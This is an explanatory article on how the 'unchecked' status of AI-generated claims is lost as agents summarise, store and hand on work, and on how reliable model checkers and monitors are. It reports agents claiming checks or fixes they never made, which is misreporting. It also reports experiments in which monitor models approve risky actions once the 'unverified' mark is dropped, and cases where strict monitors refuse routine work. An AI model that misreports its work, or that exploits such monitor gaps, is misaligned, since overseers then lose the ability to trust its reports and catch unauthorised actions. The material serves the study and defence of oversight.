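# How the unverified status of AI output gets lost as work passes between people and AI agents

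## What can be lost when AI work is handed on

When an AI system produces output, it is usually known that a machine made it and that nobody has checked it yet. People and programs then summarise, store, forward, edit and publish it. The text tends to survive these steps, but the fact that nobody checked it is often lost, and a later reader may mistake a guess for a finding. Researchers who study AI systems gave this loss several names in 2026, most of them based on the word "laundering". Journalists and courts have dealt with versions of the same problem for much longer.

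An AI model is a computer program, usually built by learning from large amounts of data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as text. Models sometimes produce fabricated output, or "hallucination", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines as inaccurate or misleading information presented as factual. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as web search and passing results on. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of agents and programs in which each works on the output of the one before.

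A handoff happens when one person, agent or program passes work to another that will rely on it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, distinguish handoffs from ordinary communication because the receiver becomes responsible for what happens next and may execute, revise or build on the work. An agent can also hand work to itself. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks engineers use compaction, in which the model replaces its working history with a short summary and continues from there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later.

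### One figure and its readers

An invented example shows how a figure's unverified status gets lost. An analyst at a consultancy uses two agents to help with a report on the housing market. The research agent finds a figure for the past year, a 12% fall in building permits, on a single web page published by a builders' trade association. It notes the figure with a link and marks it unchecked. A summarising agent condenses this note along with forty others. The analyst pastes a line of the summary into a memo, the consultancy prints the line in its report, and a ministry cites the report in a paper on housing policy.

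| Reader | What arrives | What this reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | The web page | How the association counted permits, which the page does not explain |
| Summarising agent | "Permits fell 12% (one trade web page, unchecked)", with a link | The rest of the page, unless it opens the link |
| Analyst | "Permits fell 12%, according to a trade association" | That nobody checked the figure, and that it rests on one page |
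| Consultancy's editors | "Permits are down 12%", in a memo under the analyst's name | The trade association, and the part that AI played |
| Ministry | The same sentence in a printed report | The memo, the analyst, and anyone who could answer a question about the figure |

The number is the same at every stage, and no writer had to act in bad faith. Each one shortened a text for the next reader, as the job required.

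Matters get worse when an official at the ministry tries to confirm the figure. A search now turns up the trade page, the consultancy's report and perhaps the ministry's own paper, which look like three sources. He and Yu (2026) call this false corroboration. Their paper, *Stored Is Not Supported*, describes a design for the long-term memory of AI agents and includes a strict test for avoiding the problem. Two records count as independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised original source and they share no original sources. The three housing documents all trace back to one page, so they count as one source. But the official can apply the test only if the trail back to that page still exists.

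### Provenance, verification status, confidence and authority

The trail is one of four things that can travel with a claim, and any one of them can be lost while the other three are kept. Provenance is where a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it, which doesn't establish whether the content is true. Verification status is whether anyone has checked the claim, who did so, by what method and how thoroughly. Confidence is how likely the producer of the claim thinks it is to be right. Authority is who may approve an action, such as publishing the figure or cutting a budget because of it.

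Provenance is lost if an analyst checks a 12% figure in a memo and writes "checked, 3 March" with a name beside it, but doesn't record that the figure came from an association's page. The figure's status is recorded correctly, but if the association later corrects its page, nobody will know that the memo needs to be checked again.

The summarising agent's line instead loses the verification status, because it keeps the source, "according to a trade association", but drops "unchecked". *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) gives evidence that naming the source can fall well short as a warning to AI readers. Hu's experiments used monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an action after reading notes from other agents. The monitors approved more often when a note only attributed a claim to its reporter than when it explicitly marked the claim "unverified". The gap was very wide in one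 model, with 87% approval for attribution alone and 16% for the explicit mark.

Confidence is lost less noticeably, because most formats have no place to record it. The trade page might leave it unclear whether the 12% covers the whole country or one region, and the research agent's model might rate the two readings almost equally likely. The note has room for only one reading, so the agent writes "nationally" and keeps the link and the "unchecked" mark. Shi and colleagues call this a many-to-one projection, in which a near tie and a firm conclusion produce the same search query, filled-in field or sentence. The receiver can look for new signs of trouble but cannot recover the original doubt from the text.

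An agent's confidence is also no substitute for a check. It can be 95% sure of the permit figure without having checked it. He and Yu treat a model's confidence as a matter of calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match its record, and not as evidence for a particular claim. *Knowledization* (2026) makes the related point that a single score cannot represent a correct claim that lacks any traceable support, or an incorrect one that is well formed and easy to audit.

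When work is handed on, a required approval can come to look optional. The consultancy might require the chief economist to approve every outside figure before it goes to print. A summary could keep the figure, the link, the "unchecked" mark and the agent's doubts, and still turn the rule into "the chief economist may want to take a look". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested rewrites of this kind between agents, including some that replaced a named duty with a discretionary check and some that let a past approval stand in for a current one. Software can also make it look as if someone has given approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines a case in which the interface showed a confirmation for an email and the mail gateway recorded its delivery, but a complete server log contained no grant of approval. The paper finds that this breached policy because the confirmation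 did not count as a grant.

Some designers already record these things separately. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a proposal for communication between people's personal teams of agents, gives each claim separate labelled fields for its source, verification status and confidence grade, plus an instruction to treat the claim as a hypothesis to test. None of these fields covers authority, and the proposal handles human approval elsewhere. That seems right, since even a well-checked fact doesn't give anyone permission to act on it.

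Status loss occurs when a claim survives a handoff but its verification status is dropped, weakened or detached from it. Hu describes these three forms, and the permit figure can illustrate all of them. "Permits fell 12%" drops the status. "Permits reportedly fell 12%" weakens it, keeping a hint of attribution but no longer saying that nobody checked. Detachment is harder to spot, as in "Permits fell 12%, which points to a weak year for construction. Verification not available." A reader cannot tell what the remark about verification applies to. One of the summaries in Hu's experiments had this form, with an assertion that an action was authorised and a stray closing remark about verification. A chatbot's answer can lose even more in one step. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, warn that the format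 may reduce careful work on provenance and verification to an unsourced assertion.

### Authentication, verification and the hard cases

The same Princeton report separates two kinds of check that people often lump together as "fact-checking". Authentication confirms that an item is what someone claims it is, for example that a photograph came from a camera and not from an image generator. Verification confirms facts by comparing the item with other evidence. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Establishing that the photograph is real takes a good deal of work, but it doesn't show whether the fragment belongs to an Iranian missile. Reporters at *The New York Times* had to ask experts about that.

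Authentication therefore tests provenance, while verification tests a claim. (Engineers also use "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification, as in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A claim about building permits has no specification to meet.)

The difference matters when a validly signed photograph shows a staged scene. The consultancy might illustrate its report with a photograph of a deserted building site, taken after the photographer asked the crew to step out of the frame. The camera attached a content credential, a signed record of the file's origin and edits, made to the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature is valid and the provenance is complete, but the caption, "work has stopped", is false, and nobody has checked it. In He and Yu's terms, authentication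 establishes who produced a message or file, but not whether that source was honest or accurate.

If permits did fall 12%, the research agent and the ministry are both right, but the claim remains unchecked. Until someone checks it, the ministry is right only by luck. The claim's status has still been lost, because the ministry's readers cannot tell this figure from one that a statistician confirmed. An unchecked claim should not be treated as false either. He and Yu state as a rule of their system that a lack of support for a claim does not imply that the claim is untrue.

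That confusion already affects real photographs. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, describe an authentic picture that the office of US Senator Mitch McConnell released in July 2026 to end speculation about his health. Some forensic tools found no trace of AI, others reported a low probability of AI use, and none could prove the picture genuine. They add that photographers in hostile places sometimes deliberately carry cameras without content credentials because the data could help someone track them. Their pictures look less trustworthy than those from safer places.

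A false claim can also pass a check. Suppose the analyst telephones the national statistics office, and an official reads from the wrong table and confirms a fall of 12% when the real fall was 2%. "Confirmed by telephone with the statistics office, 3 March" is then an accurate status attached to a false claim. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, makes the same distinction for decisions in organisations, where a record can truthfully describe how somebody reached a wrong decision. Problems arise when readers take "accepted" to mean "true". The word "checked" on its own is easy to misread in this way, so verification status has to include the method and extent of the check. A reader who sees "by telephone" at least knows what checking remains to be done. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which borrows from the Islamic tradition of assessing the people who transmitted a report, adds the converse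 point that a correct claim does not make an unreliable chain of transmission reliable.

These definitions apply to claims from people as well as from machines. If a builder tells the analyst that permits are down by about an eighth, the status of that claim is also "unchecked". Its provenance is different, and the analyst can ring the builder and ask about it, which may help a lot in practice. In the design by He and Yu, an authenticated message from a person can support the record that this person reported something, but it can never count as a direct observation of the thing reported.

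Claims that are edited after being checked cause the most difficulty. Say the chief economist compares "permits for new homes in the northern region fell 12%" with the official table and approves it. An editor short of space cuts it to "permits fell 12%" and leaves the "checked" label in place. The shorter sentence covers the whole country and every kind of building, which nobody has checked. A check covers only the wording that the checker saw. Any edit that alters the meaning returns the claim to "unchecked" until there is a new endorsement, meaning a recorded check that raises a claim's verification status. Nothing else may raise that status, including repetition, good typesetting or a ministry's letterhead. He and Yu's system would catch the editor's cut because it binds each identifier to one unalterable version of the content, so the shorter sentence would have to enter as a new claim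 linked to the old one.

### Failures that resemble status loss

A reader who discovers that the ministry's figure is wrong will probably blame the AI, and may be right to. The research agent may have made the number up, or the trade association may have miscounted. Better models or better sources would reduce these errors. Status loss is a separate fault. It can happen to a true claim, as it did when the ministry's figure happened to be right. A claim can also be false without any status loss. If the "unchecked" label had reached the ministry along with a wrong figure, the ministry would have been warned. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the same distinction. It examines systems that accept a weakly supported statement as an observation merely because it came through a trusted channel, and classes this as a different failure from hallucination,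 one that a more capable model would not fix.

Distortion changes the claim itself, as when the 12% becomes 21% or "permits" becomes "construction". Comparing the two texts is enough to reveal it. The same comparison would reveal no problem with the permit figure as it passes from the web page to the ministry, because the number and its meaning don't change. A claim can also be distorted and have the wrong status, as in the editor's cut, where the distorted claim keeps the original claim's status.

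The last possibility is that the status was wrong from the start. An agent may report a check that it never made, or that it made badly. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) took ten code fixes that agents in a working system had reported as done, and searched the software for the code that each report named and the place that called it. Four of the ten failed this check. Ten cases are far too few to give a rate for other systems, but they show a limit of careful handoffs, because a pipeline that preserved every "pass" would still have given later readers a false status for those four. Brandes found the same limit with written records of decisions. A false record passed every automatic check because the software could compare the record's fields only with one another, not with what had happened.

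## Whether a second model's approval counts as verification

Developers who don't want to rely on an agent's own "pass" often ask a second model to check the work. In the housing example, a checking agent might read "permits fell 12% (one trade web page, unchecked)" and reply that the figure looks right. The pipeline would then change "unchecked" to "checked". Romanchuk and Bondar argue that such an approval adds nothing to the claim, however good the second model is. They are partly right, but they leave out cases where someone has measured how often the checker is wrong.

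### The argument against approval by a model

The argument starts from warrant, a philosophical term for what turns a true belief into knowledge. In Romanchuk and Bondar's version, a claim P has warrant if a chain of justification links it to observations through admissible rules of inference. They write this as warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations and I is the set of rules. Warrant grows when the claim gains more observations or a stronger set of rules.

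A step in a pipeline can therefore add warrant only by bringing in a new observation or by applying a new validated rule, one whose correctness somebody has independently established, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. For the permit figure, opening the statistics office's own table would add an observation, and recalculating the percentage from the monthly counts would apply a validated rule. Asking another model whether 12% sounds right would do neither. Semantic laundering, strictly defined, occurs when a weakly warranted claim crosses a boundary such as a tool call and is then treated as strongly warranted, although no step added an observation or applied a validated rule.

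The paper then sorts an agent's tools into three classes. Observer tools, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computation tools transform existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting or filtering them. Generator tools, which include every language model, produce new propositions. A system may treat the results of observer and computation tools as observations, but not the output of generator tools. According to the paper, common agent frameworks don't record which class a tool belongs to.

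From this follows what Romanchuk and Bondar call the theorem of inevitable self-licensing. It rests on three assumptions about how a system works:

1. The outputs of the agent and of its tools are propositions of one type, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, regardless of the tool's class.
3. The system gives each proposition a status (assert it, assert it conditionally, or refuse it), and text from a model can influence that status.

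In the proof, model A writes a claim and calls a tool that passes it to model B, which returns an opinion. The system records this opinion as an observation (the second assumption), and the opinion can help set the status of A's claim (the third). But the opinion is the same type of thing as the claim, a proposition generated by a model (the first). Model-generated propositions therefore help set the status of model-generated propositions, which the paper calls circular justification. Replacing B with a stronger model doesn't remove the circularity, because the stronger model's output would be of the same type.

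The paper illustrates this with a sketch of a program. An agent running on GPT-5 mini is given a task and a tool named "risk_expert", described as a tool that assesses task risk. The tool only calls another model, GPT-5.2, and instructs it to assess the task's risk. When the agent calls the tool, the software running the agent adds the answer to the conversation as a tool result, as it would for a database query. The agent then recommends an action based on that answer, although nothing beyond the task description has been consulted. An auditor who later asks what the expert's opinion was based on can only be told "patterns in model weights".

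In a second example, which involves no tool, an "analyst" agent proposes prioritizing a task, a "validator" agent agrees, and the system adds the agreement to the evidence and marks the claim "validated".

### How well the premises hold

Romanchuk and Bondar present the theorem as applying to a common design, not every possible one, and offer no measurements. Its importance depends on how closely real systems match its assumptions and on whether the circularity causes harm.

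The second assumption is the easiest to remove. A designer can do this with the paper's proposed remedy, which is to label each tool with its class and keep the output of generators out of the observations. Labeling each item a tool returns would be safer than labeling the tool, because a tool's class may not match what it returns. A database query counts as an observer, but the database may hold a summary that a model wrote. A search agent is built on a generator, but it may return an exact passage from the statistics office's website, which is a new observation.

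The first assumption is stronger than the paper's own example supports. The software in the sketch marks the expert's answer as a tool result, so the agent can tell it apart from its own words. The mark records how the answer arrived, but not whether the tool looked at anything. Real systems may well make this distinction and still have the fault the paper describes.

The third assumption is only that model output can influence a claim's status. Few designers would dispute this, since it is true of any pipeline in which a reviewing model can pass or stop work. But such influence can be appropriate, as when confidence in a claim rises by exactly as much as the reviewer's track record justifies.

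The argument's weak point is its inference that support between propositions of the same type is circular. Two witnesses to a road accident both give human testimony, and the second statement still supports the first, though it would add little if the second witness had only heard the first one's account. Whether support is circular in a harmful way depends on whether the two opinions share a source of error, which can't be determined from the type of proposition. An approval is also a limited sort of observation, because the system has observed that model B approved the claim. Its value as evidence about building permits depends on how B usually responds to right and wrong claims.

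Romanchuk and Bondar rule out this reply by counting only validated rules and excluding anything a model generates by chance processes. On their definitions, even an ideal model's approval would add no warrant. That is hard to accept for a reader deciding whether to believe the figure. If a checker had wrongly approved nothing in ten thousand tests on similar claims, its approval of the next claim would be a good reason to believe it. The definitions better suit an auditor, who has to trace a decision back to what somebody observed and can't do that with a reliable checker that only returns "approved".

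### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval can be worked out from three numbers. Suppose that 80% of an agent's claims are right, and that a checker approves 95% of the right claims and 40% of the wrong ones. The probability that an approved claim is right is then

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 0.90.

The approval raises the probability that the claim is right from 80% to about 90%, even though the checker is a model and has looked at nothing new. But if whatever misled the author also misleads the checker, so that it approves 95% of wrong claims as well as 95% of right ones, the probability after approval is 0.76 / 0.95, or 80%, the same as before. The table gives the same calculation for 100 claims.

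| Checker | Right claims approved (of 80) | Wrong claims approved (of 20) | Approved claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most of the author's errors | 76 | 8 | about 90% |
| Shares the author's errors | 76 | 19 | 80% |

The useless checker produces the more reassuring report, since it approves 95 of the 100 claims and the useful checker approves 84. But 12 of the 16 claims that the useful checker rejects are wrong, compared with only one of the five that the useless checker rejects. A person with limited time would therefore know to start with the useful checker's rejections.

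*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to compare checkers. Its "verifier gain" is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example, it is about 10 percentage points for the first checker and zero for the second. Both checkers approve 95% of right claims, so the difference comes from how often they approve the author's wrong claims. That rate has to be measured on this author's mistakes, because a checker may catch other models' errors and miss the author's.

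### How far models share their errors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models share a large part of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, a second accurate model may be more likely to repeat the mistakes the first one does make.

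In the same study, judge models graded other models using their own answers as the answer key. A judge therefore marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider.

Adding more checkers helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't select it when a wrong answer was more popular.

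*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is equivalent to when their errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They did this for 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all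 be wrong together.

People share errors too, though apparently fewer. On the same measure, human annotators in Kohli's three main datasets were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and compares this with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the human range comes from earlier research and an unexpected event can make all forecasters err in the same direction.

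A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family (a group of related models, such as Llama or Qwen) than the model being checked. The evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Checking across families brought the largest gains, and models gained least from checking their own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions that they or a related model had produced. One possible reason for the small gains from self-checking is that newer models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

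Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much less benefit from mixing families. They had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

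The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and up to 5% if the weaker model shared all of the better model's errors. In the experiments, simple classifiers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, which is a good reason to measure the pair in use rather than rely on the models being from different families.

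The two studies set different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. The checkers in Lu and colleagues' experiments read solutions that another model had written, while the models in the later study judged claims that neither had written. Belonging to the same model family probably matters more when one model reviews the other's work, as a checking agent in a pipeline usually does. A checker from another family therefore seems worth using, but using one doesn't establish that its errors are independent of the first model's.

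Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both sentences, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair jointly accepted in their written verdicts was false, but the test could prove only that 2% to 11% was false. It misses every case in which both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one. The paper proves that verdicts cannot rule out such cases without the right answers or further assumptions. Measuring a checker's error rate requires somebody to compare its verdicts with answers established in some other way.

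### Judging work that has no answer key

For much of what agents produce, such as research plans and policy advice, known correct answers are scarce and expert opinion is the best available standard. Model judges have done worse here. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals and compared their verdicts with those of experts on 327 of them. With a standard prompt, the models on average approved 91% of the sound proposals and 65% of the unsound ones. At those rates, if 80% of proposals were sound, a model's approval would raise the probability that a proposal is sound from 80% to only about 85%. A stricter prompt cut the approval of unsound proposals to 15%. But a combined score that gives equal weight to sound and unsound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, which suggests that the models also rejected many sound proposals under the stricter prompt. An error rate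 measured with one prompt can therefore be useless once the prompt changes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and were held with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss.

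Nearly all models scored too close to chance to distinguish from guessing, given each model's margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents' abilities.

These scores measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In a LessWrong comment on *TASTE*, a reader objected that people and models had both put in too little effort, since the people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models had no web search. More time and tools might well raise both scores. For now, a pipeline that marks a research plan "checked" because a model preferred it would treat a result close to chance as verification.

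### What a check must record

A second model's approval can count as an endorsement if later readers can tell how much it should change their minds. The record therefore needs to state how the second model checked the work, how independent the check was, what it covered, and the check's known error rate.

The method entry records what the checker did. "Compared the sentence with the statistics office's table" describes a new observation, and a computer-checked proof is an application of a validated rule. "Read the sentence and found it plausible" describes neither, and its value depends entirely on the checker's track record. Where possible, the entry should come from a log of what the program did, since some lawyers have filed invented citations after trusting a check that a tool had supposedly made.

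To judge whether a check was independent, a reader needs to know which model wrote the claim, which model checked it, and what the checker saw beforehand. If the checker saw the author's reasoning or an earlier approval, it may have just followed them. Hu cites studies in which endorsements from a higher authority made models more confident in wrong answers and sometimes overrode a correct judgement. A checker should therefore give its verdict before it sees anyone else's. Five approvals that all rest on the same trade association's page shouldn't count as five checks, even if five different companies built the models.

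A check's scope is the exact wording and the part of the claim that the checker examined. A model that confirms that the trade page contains the number 12% has checked a quotation, but not whether permits fell.

Stating a checker's error rate takes two figures, the share of right claims it approves and the share of wrong claims it approves, both measured on similar claims by the same kind of author. Kim and colleagues likewise advise calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers. Saying only that approved claims are "90% reliable" would mislead when the author changes. If half of a new author's claims are right, only about 70% of those the useful checker approves will be right, even if its two rates stay the same. A small test also leaves the rates uncertain. If a test on 20 wrong claims gives an approval rate of 40%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to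 64%, and the chance that an approved claim in the original example is right would be between about 86% and 95%.

If nobody has measured these rates, and model B has made no new observation and applied no validated rule, the record can still include model B's approval of the permit figure on 3 March, but the figure should stay marked "unchecked".

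## How AI agents drop the word "unverified" when they summarise and store

An "unchecked" mark is useful only if it reaches whoever acts on the claim. In a pipeline, the text usually passes through at least one model that shortens it, and a one-word mark is easy to cut. Hu measured how often models drop the mark during ordinary summarising and note-taking, with no intent to deceive, and what the next model does as a result.

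### How a missing mark affects approvals

Hu wrote 56 requests that an organisation's agents might handle. Forty were risky, meaning a monitor should approve them only with proper authorisation. One was to give a contractor temporary access to a company's analytics dashboard. The other 16 were routine jobs that a monitor should approve, such as restarting a test server that keeps returning errors.

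Eleven models acted as monitors. Nine were small models that ran locally, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two were hosted models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each monitor received every request in four versions. One version contained no claim about authorisation. The other three each added one statement: "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", the bare sentence "this action is authorized", or that sentence with "VERIFIED" in front of it. The table shows how often six of the monitors approved the risky requests.

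| Monitor | No claim | Marked "unverified" | Bare claim | Marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the "unverified" mark raised approval from 5% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% in Qwen2.5-14B. The monitors approved the unmarked claim about as often as the one marked "verified", with the two rates within six percentage points of each other in every local model.

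The "unverified" mark also lowered approval below the level seen with no claim at all. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky requests when the note made no claim about authorisation. Adding the claim without the mark raised approval by only about 22 points, while adding it with the mark lowered approval by 66 points, which accounts for most of the 89-point gap between the two versions. In this model, "unverified" seems to have worked as a warning about the whole request.

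Six of the 11 monitors approved most of the risky requests even when the mark was visible. Mistral-7B approved all of them, Gemma-2-9B 89%, Qwen2.5-1.5B 83%, Qwen2.5-0.5B 78% and OLMo-2-7B 65%. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost nothing when the note contained no claim of authorisation, but approved 99% when the note included a claim labelled in capitals as unverified. Preserving the mark would do little to protect a pipeline that relied on one of these models.

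The bare version lacked both the mark and the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "unverified". Hu tested the wording separately on three monitors. Naming only the source worked less well than "unverified" in all three, and barely restrained Qwen2.5-14B. Calling a claim "requester-reported" left approval at 19% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5% for "unverified", and at 67% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 49%. "Unconfirmed" worked roughly as well as "unverified", and an explicit warning brought approval down to zero in all three.

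### Losses in summaries and in stored notes

Hu tested how often models drop the unverified status unprompted by giving them notes that contained a claim explicitly marked as unverified and asking for a summary or a shorter note to keep in memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read 60 summaries and 250 memory notes without being told which model had written them. They counted the status as lost if the text presented authorisation as a fact and gave no sign that it was unverified.

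The summaries lost the unverified status entirely in 10–13% of cases, depending on which of the two readers counted. Including summaries that only weakened it raises the figure to 17%. The memory notes lost it far more often, in 36–90% of cases.

| Model | Summaries that lost the status (of 12) | Memory notes that lost it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–7 | 66% |
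| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not in this test | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | not in this test |

Almost all the losses in summaries came from the smallest model, but using a better model may not be enough to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B kept the unverified status in all 12 of its summaries but dropped it from 90% of its memory notes. The type of text a model writes seems to matter at least as much as which model writes it. However, the two tests used different scenarios, and the samples were small. A model with no losses in 12 summaries could still have a true loss rate of up to about 24%.

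The rates also depend on how losses are counted. A search for the literal mark would put the losses in memory notes at 60–100%, because it would count a note as a loss even if it gave the same warning in other words. GPT-4o-mini, which Hu first tried as a judge, classified 75% of the summaries as having lost the status, about six times the rate that the stronger models found. No people labelled the notes, so the lower figures also rely on AI judges, although the two stronger models agreed on 56 of the 60 summaries.

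Hu then joined the steps into a pipeline. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised each note, Qwen2.5-7B shortened the summary for storage, and a third model, the monitor, decided whether to approve the action. The three monitors tested had approved between 0% and 5% of the risky requests with the original mark in place, but approved between 57% and 81% after the two rewrites.

In the same test, the monitors rejected 47%, 57% and 100% of the routine requests when the mark was in place, and none after the rewrites. These requests also carried unverified claims of authorisation. The mark had made the monitors more cautious about everything, without making them better at telling risky requests from safe ones. A team whose monitor blocks half of its routine work may well decide to remove the mark.

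### Why the words can survive and still fail

The summariser in that pipeline was the weakest in the audit, so Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. The share of notes that kept the wording of the status rose from 59% to 98%. Still, approval of risky actions fell by only about ten points, to 48% in one monitor and 43% in another, compared with 4% or less with the original mark.

Hu's explanation is that the summaries often separated the caveat from the claim by moving it to a short closing sentence. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The pipeline also changed the length and tone of the notes, which may have affected the monitors. A separate test put the same caveat either next to the claim or at the end of the note. Qwen2.5-7B's approval rate was 57% with the caveat next to the claim and 99% with it at the end, but Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 58% and 63%. Only four notes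 per monitor were usable, because the others had lost the claim of authorisation.

An obvious fix is to mark the note as unverified again before the monitor reads it. For each monitor, Hu took 15 risky requests whose unverified status the pipeline had removed and added the tag "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported". Approval fell from 85% to 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 41% for Qwen2.5-14B. With the original mark, these monitors had approved no more than 8% of the same requests.

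Instructions to the models gave mixed results. One instruction was for the monitor to refuse any action whose authorisation nobody had verified, whoever had asserted it. With this instruction, the presence of the "unverified" mark no longer affected whether Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B approved risky actions. The missing mark affected Qwen2.5-1.5B more than before, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many legitimate requests even when their authorisation was marked "verified". Telling the summariser to preserve the status worked fully for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but only partly for the Qwen models.

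Putting the status in a labelled field didn't reliably preserve it either when a model was free to rewrite the field. Hu put the status in JSON, a common format for structured data, and had a model summarise the result. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in 85–88% of cases, compared with 20–25% when the same content was in prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it every time in prose but only 10% of the time as a JSON field.

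Hu concludes that software should carry the status separately, attached to the claim, and that the monitor should read it there. Hu doesn't build such a system, but Cao and Dou have tested structured records, and Shi and colleagues have proposed passing on information from a model's hidden state along with its text.

### How losses add up over several handoffs

A claim often goes through several handoffs, so even a 10% loss at each one adds up. If a claim loses its status with probability q at each handoff, independently of the others, the share of claims that still have their status after n handoffs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows the result for three of the loss rates that Hu found, roughly the rate for the summaries and the rates for two of the memory models.

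| Loss at each handoff | After 1 | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 36% | 64% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 1% | under 0.1% |

If 10% of the claims still labelled "unverified" lose that label at each handoff, 59% of claims still have it after five handoffs. At a loss rate of 36%, the lowest for memory notes, 11% still have it.

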